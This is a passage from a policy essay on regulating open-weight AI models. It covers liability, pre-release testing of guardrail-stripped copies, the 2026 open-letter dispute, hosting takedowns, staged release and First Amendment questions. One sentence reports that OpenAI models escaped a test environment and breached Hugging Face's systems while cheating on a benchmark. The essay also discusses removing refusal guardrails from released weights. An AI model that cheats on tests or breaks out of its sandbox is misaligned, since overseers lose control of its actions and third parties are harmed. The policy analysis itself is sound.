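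Outside testers would help, but they may not be fully independent. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of leading AI companies founded many of the main testing organisations, and thinks it reasonable to suppose that many of these founders still hold shares in those companies. The testers also depend on developers' goodwill for access before release. Anyone can test an open-weight model after release, but that is too late to stop publication. A legal right to earlier access would solve part of the problem.

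A smooth scale would also give too much credit for small improvements. Raising the cost of removal from $1,200 to $2,400 makes almost no difference when one person can pay it and share the stripped model with everyone. It would make more sense to give no credit until removal costs more than a serious criminal group would spend, and a lot of credit after that.

Varying the credit by harm and user lets regulators reward refusal training in the cases where it works, while still rewarding durable guardrails where durability matters. The main weakness is that a developer would argue for whichever shares favoured its model, and the regulator would have little data to dispute them. Officials could reduce the arguing by publishing standard shares for each type of harm and revising them as evidence came in.

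Regulators would still have to decide which harms count as catastrophic. Ramakrishnan describes a similar difficulty with strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" capabilities. A model that can attack a power grid on its own clearly qualifies. Models that find flaws in sophisticated code, or only in simple code, are harder to classify because their abilities differ in degree. The same cyber skills can lead to a petty theft or a national emergency, so a regulator would have to credit the same guardrail differently depending on the target.

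### Why liability can discourage testing

If credit comes only through lawsuits, a developer has a reason not to find out how dangerous its model is without guardrails, because an alarming result could become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan compares this to litigation over toxic substances, where a company can rationally decide that testing its own product isn't in its interest. Unlike makers of cars and chemicals, AI developers in the United States mostly have no regulator that can order them to test.

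Replacing negligence with strict liability wouldn't solve the problem. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of fault would still raise the amount a jury awards, and that proof of causation would become even more valuable to plaintiffs.

He suggests several changes that legislatures could make:

- A developer that wrongfully injures someone would pay extra damages if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm.
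- It would also pay extra if it hadn't employed competent independent investigators to look for that kind of risk.
- After some catastrophes, directors and officers would be personally liable if the company had used no such investigators.
- A developer could face penalties if it had left out a specific precaution that a comparable developer used, and the omission plausibly caused a catastrophe.

The penalty for omitted precautions could have a large effect on open-weight models. If courts accepted OpenAI's test of gpt-oss as a precaution that developers can be penalized for omitting, every comparable developer would have a reason to run a similar test. One careful company could therefore raise the standard for the rest. But companies might also be reluctant to be the first to adopt a precaution, since each new one would add to everyone's exposure to liability.

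Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough. A developer facing a ruinous claim might take bigger risks to earn its way out, because it would have little left to lose. He wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check their work. In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

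Requiring developers to test a model with its guardrails removed before release would stop them from choosing not to know how it behaves. A legislature could also bar plaintiffs from using a properly reported test to claim punitive damages. But an unconditional bar would protect a developer that released the weights despite a terrible result, so the protection should apply only if the developer acted on the result.

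### The dispute of July and August 2026

A public argument about open weights began in July 2026 after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the open-weight model came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese companies.

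#### The open letter

Twenty-five companies and groups signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, on 24 July. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The letter accepts that modified versions of open models are "difficult to trace or reverse". But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that openness lets many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards. It also favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

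The point about defenders is strong for cybersecurity, but the comparison with open-source software is less convincing for guardrails. Users want the update when programmers fix a flaw in shared software, whereas someone running a stripped model has no reason to install a better guardrail. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also risky when the developer can't withdraw the weights afterwards.

In a blog post, Nvidia acknowledged that people may try to weaken a model's safeguards, but said that such risks are not unique to open systems. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) mentions an example from the same month, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The incident shows that closed models need strong safeguards too, but it has little bearing on how much credit a removable safeguard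 deserves.

The signatories had commercial reasons to support the letter. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, Meta and Mistral publish weights, and Hugging Face hosts them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* says none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta had opened access to its closed Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models but have also released open ones, signed a few days later.

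#### Amodei's reply and Masnick's criticism

Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, did not sign, replied on its website. He said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights and described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomed industry proposals that would exempt weaker models built by startups and universities. He thinks testing should determine whether open models are riskier.

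Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years at best. His distinction between biology and other fields supports varying credit by type of harm. But it's unclear from the statement whether the tests would use a stripped copy. If they used only the shipped version, mandatory testing could amount to giving refusal training full credit.

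Anthropic sells closed models and has released no open ones. Amodei admits that banning Chinese open models would protect American companies from competition, though he says that has never been his goal. Anthropic also has a specific grievance, because the White House has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model (distillation). The Next Web argues that this gives Anthropic an unflattering reason to want restrictions but doesn't make its safety case wrong.

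Mike Masnick, a longtime advocate of open and locally run models, was much harsher in an article for Techdirt (2026). Amodei also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and Masnick asks what that has to do with safety if tests would catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them. This is a good objection to distillation controls as a defence against misuse, but Amodei mainly justifies them as a way to stop authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States, which testing wouldn't do.

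Masnick also warns that mandatory testing could become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford, which would protect them from smaller rivals. How serious this is depends on the rule. Any company that can afford to train a model can easily afford to remove its refusals. Expert assessments of the stripped model's capabilities cost more, and a full set of durability tests would cost more still. Scaled credit would therefore favour large companies more than a no-credit rule that exempts weak models would.

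#### The case for overseeing downstream use

In its 2024 brief, Stanford HAI recommends that policymakers focus on how people use models, sharing information and reducing risks, instead of distinguishing between open and closed models. The recommendation draws on experiments by Qi and colleagues, several of whom wrote the brief. Fine-tuning had weakened the guardrails of a closed model as well as an open one, so they considered the two closer in risk than their release methods suggested.

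The researchers did that work with IBM, which later signed the open letter. This is at most a modest conflict of interest, since the brief came out more than two years before the letter and the experiments exposed weaknesses in both open and closed models.

Downstream oversight works well for those who customise models. An official can require a bank that fine-tunes a model to retest it before letting customers use it. But officials can do very little under this approach when an unknown user runs a copy stripped of its guardrails at home. For those users, the difference between open and closed models still matters, because only a closed model's provider can watch for misuse and cut off access.

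### Duties on hosting sites

None of the four rules does anything about stripped copies that are already online. In the invented example, one such copy cut the credit for everyday harm from 63% to 44%. If hosting sites removed stripped copies quickly, some casual users would go back to the model as shipped, and the credit would rise again. Takedowns would make less difference to catastrophic misuse, because determined attackers would search harder for a copy or strip the guardrails themselves.

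MacCarthy would go further and ban models that fail a safety review. Critics say a ban would be futile because weights spread around the world within minutes. He answers that attackers would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. His answer is too optimistic for small models, which people can share privately and run on a laptop, but more plausible for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them.

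MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts leave a serious gap. He suggests cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, and making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the US market.

Short of a ban, regulators could require sites to remove stripped copies of models above a set level of danger, check new uploads against files they have already removed, and verify the identity of people who upload modified versions of those models. Security researchers would need an exception. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would also expose commercial hosts to liability, which might lead them to remove harmless models as well.

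### Licence terms that someone could enforce

Most licence terms do little against misuse because no one enforces them. A developer could make enforcement more likely by putting the restrictions in the licence itself and requiring people to accept them before downloading the model. It could also require businesses that fine-tune the model to test its refusals afterwards and pass any warnings on to their customers.

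Those terms would have some effect on a bank or law firm, which can be traced and has a reputation to protect, but almost none on a pseudonymous uploader. Even a successful claim for breach of licence would usually compensate the developer, not anyone harmed. A regulator could reasonably give a little credit for enforceable terms when the risk comes from customisers, and none when it comes from deliberate attackers.

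In the EU, a developer can lose the open-source exemption if its licence limits how people use, change or share the model. A legislature that wants developers to impose safety terms would need to make sure they don't lose other legal advantages by doing so.

### Staged release

A developer can also release a model gradually. Ramakrishnan distinguishes structured release, in which different users get different levels of access, from staged release, in which access widens over time. An open-weight developer could combine the two by first running the model on its own servers, then giving the weights to vetted companies, and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming was found.

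Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out that each component of an AI system can be more or less open. A developer could therefore publish its documentation and testing tools while holding back the weights.

The delay is useful partly because people often discover what a model can do only after it comes out, and a developer that still controls the weights can change its plans. Defenders also get time to prepare. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first. If everyone gets the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish fixing their software. Anthropic did this with a closed model, giving it to operators of critical infrastructure before releasing it more widely.

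Staged release has an advantage over refusal training because its benefits arrive before anyone can strip the model's guardrails, and stripping them later doesn't cancel those benefits. A regulator could safely credit a head start that lets hospitals and software companies fix their systems. Mistral offered Large 4 through its own service for at least three weeks before publishing the weights, which is long enough to notice some problems but probably too short for many organisations to act on them. The head start also disappears if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

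Waiting has a downside for people who can't safely use a hosted service. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a December 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that activists need open models to fight authoritarian governments. An activist who runs a model privately leaves no chat logs on a company's servers. This is a good reason to publish useful models that are safe enough without their guardrails, but a weak reason to release a model that would seriously help someone make a biological weapon.

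### Whether publishing weights is speech

If a regulator can refuse permission to publish weights, American developers may argue that this power violates their First Amendment right to free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks publication instead of punishing it afterward.

The argument comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department required a licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein because programmers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to each other. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, explains that the decision has no legal force. The court withdrew it to rehear the case,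 and the government settled before the rehearing.

Later courts agreed that source code can be speech, but that didn't always protect the publisher. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against distributing a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. *The Open Weight Paradox* therefore goes too far in suggesting that courts will apply the strictest form of review to any limit on publishing code.

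Rozenshtein thinks weights have an even weaker claim to protection than source code, because they are billions of numbers that even experts can't read and their main use is to make a computer do something. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who publishes weights mainly to protest AI regulation.

Others disagree about how much protection weights deserve:

- Another article in Lawfare argues that language models are a form of "pure speech", because they are models of expression. On that view, the government would need a compelling reason for a restriction and would have to draft it narrowly.
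- Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still class limits on open release as a prior restraint.
- Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it protects a company's choices about guardrails, as it protects an editor's choices. If courts agreed, a law requiring refusal training could face a challenge as well as a law restricting release.

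The case against First Amendment protection for model weights seems stronger when the government acts because of what a model can do, regardless of the ideas it might express. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about California's SB 1047, concludes that courts should uphold limits based on severe hazards. The test it expects many courts to use requires the government to have an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech and to restrict no more speech than that aim requires.

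The article does name versions that could fail, including safety standards that officials deliberately set impossibly high. Officials who adopt a durability rule could face that accusation, because no refusal safeguard in TamperBench survived the worst attacks. The regulator's best answer would be to let developers also qualify by showing that the stripped model isn't dangerous enough to matter. According to the article, a state could also lawfully make a developer shelve a hazardous model until safety techniques improve.

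No court appears to have settled whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. When courts have allowed officials to license films and other speech, they have generally required clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. Those protections would benefit developers even if weights are not speech, since a company with a finished model loses money while it waits for a license.

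A government could also regulate exports, but that works much better for hosted models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Officials could not have cut off access to published weights this way. An earlier export rule had exempted published weights from licensing because the government thought their benefits then outweighed their risks, but officials moved to withdraw that rule in May 2025.

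Credit that affects only damages or fines is less open to the prior restraint objection, because the developer can publish the model before any dispute is settled. But damages awarded years after a release can't undo it. Requiring developers to publish their test results could also violate the First Amendment, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, which describes California as an early test case. A confidential report to the regulator would probably be easier to defend than a published one, but companies that build on the model wouldn't see the results.
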